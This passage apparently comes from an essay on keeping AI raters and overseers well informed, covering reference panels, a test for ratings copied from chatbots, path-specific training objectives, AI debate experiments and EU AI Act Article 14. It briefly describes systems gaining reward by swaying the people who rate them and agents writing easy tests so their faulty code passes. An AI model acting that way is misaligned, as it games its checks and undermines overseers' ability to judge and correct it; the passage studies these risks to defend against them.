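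Paying people for correct answers helps protect their judgement a little. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they were paid for correct answers, the rate with advice rose to 7%, and they overrode the advice more often. A developer can't use such payments when asking raters which of two accurate replies they prefer, because that question has no correct answer.

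All of these measures address the direct channel. Nobody seems to have tested a similar warning on a ranked feed, and such a warning probably wouldn't stop a post from coming to mind later.

### Panels with different reading

A reference panel is a group of raters who read only specified material, such as original documents and full articles that no AI has ranked or summarised. Comparing its ratings with another panel's can reveal contamination that neither panel could detect from its own ratings alone.

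Suppose 1,000 ordinary raters compare answers about AI regulation, and 58% pick B. Splitting the panel at random wouldn't reveal a problem, because each half would again pick B about 58% of the time. Suppose the developer had also randomly assigned 1,000 similar people to the reference diet for the previous month, and 52% of them pick B. On pairs of answers about recipes, both panels pick B 61% of the time. The 6-point gap on regulation, with no gap on recipes, estimates contamination relative to the reference diet, but it doesn't establish which panel made better choices.

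Random assignment is essential, because people who volunteer to read original documents probably already differ from other raters. A reference panel of 100 people would be more practical, but its result would have a margin of error of about 10 points if each person made only one choice. Having each person rate 50 pairs could reduce that to 2 or 3 points, provided their individual leanings did not vary much.

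A developer could also assign several panels of raters different things to read, such as a business newspaper, a ranked feed and reports by safety researchers. Agreement between the panels would suggest that a rating doesn't depend much on what raters read, and disagreement would identify the questions where it does. But comparing the panels would not reveal a failure that was missing from everything they read.

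Paying 100 people $20 an hour to read for an hour each working day would cost $10,000 a week. The developer would also have to check that they did the reading, as Broockman and Kalla did with surprise quizzes. Switching to a chronological feed would cost less but be less useful, because people would still follow the accounts that the ranked feed had suggested.

No published study appears to have tried either arrangement with people who rate AI, and the nearest evidence comes from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven AI judges read a debate, discuss it and answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panels mixed different models and personas. When every judge was a copy of the same model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, and judges who held a correct minority view gave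 it up more often than judges who held a wrong one. The study varied the judges but not what they had read, so it only indirectly supports combining overseers who have read different things.

### Detecting ratings copied from a chatbot

Some raters may paste the task into a chatbot and submit its choice. Software that detects AI-written text can't catch this when the answer is only "A" or "B". Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a test that compares raters with one another, without needing to know the correct answers.

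The developer first asks a language model the same questions and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the method calculates:

score = agreement with another rater on the same question − agreement across different questions

Suppose two honest raters each pick A on 70% of the questions where the model picks A. Their answers to different questions would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If their answers to the same question match 66% of the time, the score is the difference, 0.08. They match more often than chance because both are responding to something in the questions that the model's answer doesn't capture. A rater who copies the model always picks A on these questions, so the copier matches an honest rater 70% of the time whether the questions are the same or different, and the score is zero.

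Zhang and colleagues checked their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, then added simulated cheats. Their method was the most reliable of those they compared when a crowd mixed honest raters with cheats. It works best if the developer's model resembles the one the cheats use, and it is less reliable against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's.

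The method can't detect a feed's influence on raters' judgement. A rater who has been swayed by a week of slanted posts but answers honestly does nothing that the test is designed to detect. Raters who share a feed might even score higher, since the posts would give them a common reason to agree on particular questions.

### Training that gives no credit for influence

Other proposals change the system's incentives, because a system may gain by influencing the people who rate it. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which exclude from a system's reward any gain that comes through a chosen route, such as a change in the rater's beliefs. The developer estimates what the rater would have believed under a baseline and calculates the reward as if the rater held those beliefs.

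In the example of the company with a feed and a chatbot, a path-specific objective would score every feed as if approval were 74%, its level after the chronological feed, whatever users said. If a percentage point of approval is worth half a click, light coverage of the harm would score 67 and heavy coverage 69, so the company would no longer gain by hiding the harm.

But the feed now chooses heavy coverage, as a feed ranked by clicks alone would, so it still lowers users' actual approval. The objective removes the reward for influencing users but does not prevent the influence. Using it also requires choosing a baseline and having a good estimate of what users would have thought under it.

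A different design trains the system on an overseer's judgement of how good each proposed action looks beforehand, and ignores what happens later. In simulations that Farquhar and co-authors published in 2025, this prevented AI agents from learning tricks that take several steps, such as writing easy tests so that their own faulty code would pass. A feed trained this way would get no reward for making next week's users happier with the company. However, the system can't learn a useful plan if the overseer fails to foresee its value. The overseer's approval could also reflect what they have read in the feed.

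Outside audits for slant don't rely on the company's training choices. An auditor could start from an independent list of AI successes and failures and count how many of each a feed or summary tool showed its users. This would give overseers coverage rates they can't work out from the feed itself. The auditor would have to repeat the count often because companies change their systems. Nobody has tested whether publishing such figures corrects anyone's judgement.

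### Debate before a judge who already has a view

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each model has a reason to point out what the other has left out, which should help against one-sided evidence. Debate might also correct a false belief that the judge picked up from earlier reading. Two experiments have tested this with people who already held views.

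Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing either a debate or a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology as topics, such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic.

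| Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| Science and technology | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate helped most clearly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with the single adviser and 9% of sessions with debate. For sceptics, debate's advantage over the adviser was small enough to be due to chance. The two groups also started with nearly equal accuracy, so their general views evidently had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can overcome a strong prior belief.

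The second experiment chose its claims so that a false general belief would lead to a false specific one. Its judges' accuracy rose by 16 points, but only to 58% on questions with two possible answers. The reported percentages imply about 92 judges in that group, too few to rule out guessing. Their accuracy also started below 50%, so some of the rise may be because their first scores were low by chance.

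Carro and colleagues got better results from the same judges by combining them into groups and weighting their votes by confidence. The groups were right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Discussion between the human judges brought no further improvement. AI judges are a doubtful replacement for humans because debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

The single adviser in both experiments was wrong about half the time, so it was easier to beat than a real assistant, which is usually right. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people question a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Neither the people who could only talk to it (right 69% of the time) nor those who also saw arguments for both answers (73%) did better than the model.

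Debate is slow for routine rating work, at about 11 minutes a session in the COVID-19 experiment. It also helps only with questions that someone has already raised. If an auditor's reading never covered unsafe medical advice, nobody would set up a debate about it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

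Making overseers aware is roughly equivalent to warning them, and the experiments suggest that warnings help only partly. The article contains no instruction for overseers to record their own judgement first. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't specify what adequate supervision consists of or what skills overseers need.

Article 14's provision on automation bias covers the output of the system under oversight, not the ambient channel, such as a feed that shaped the overseer's opinions the week before. The article also leaves out many of the relevant overseers. Voters have no role under it, and paid raters do most of their work during training. An employer could use the duty to explain a system's limits as a reason to give overseers a full list of its known failures. This would partly make up for a feed that left them out, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such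 a list.

### The risk of leaving overseers less informed

Overseers without any AI tools could know less than the systems they judge, and might not understand the evidence well enough to find faults in it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI and 37.2% without it. The model alone scored 77.1%. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the AI.

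AI help can make some judgements worse even when it improves average accuracy. In the experiment with meals, participants with AI help did worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation can get some of the benefits of both aided and unaided judgement by having one group judge with AI and another without it, or by collecting each person's judgement before giving them access to the AI. It would then need to investigate disagreements, since either judgement could be wrong.

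A related objection is that someone has to choose what a reference panel reads. If the developer picks the documents, the company under scrutiny has again selected its overseers' information. A list from the company's critics could be just as slanted, and original documents often come from the company itself. A partial answer is to have a developer, a regulator and an outside group each draw up a list, publish all three, and report contamination separately against each one. If the ordinary raters differ from all three panels in the same direction, the choice of list probably doesn't explain the difference. If they differ from only one panel, the difference may be due more to that panel's list than to the raters.
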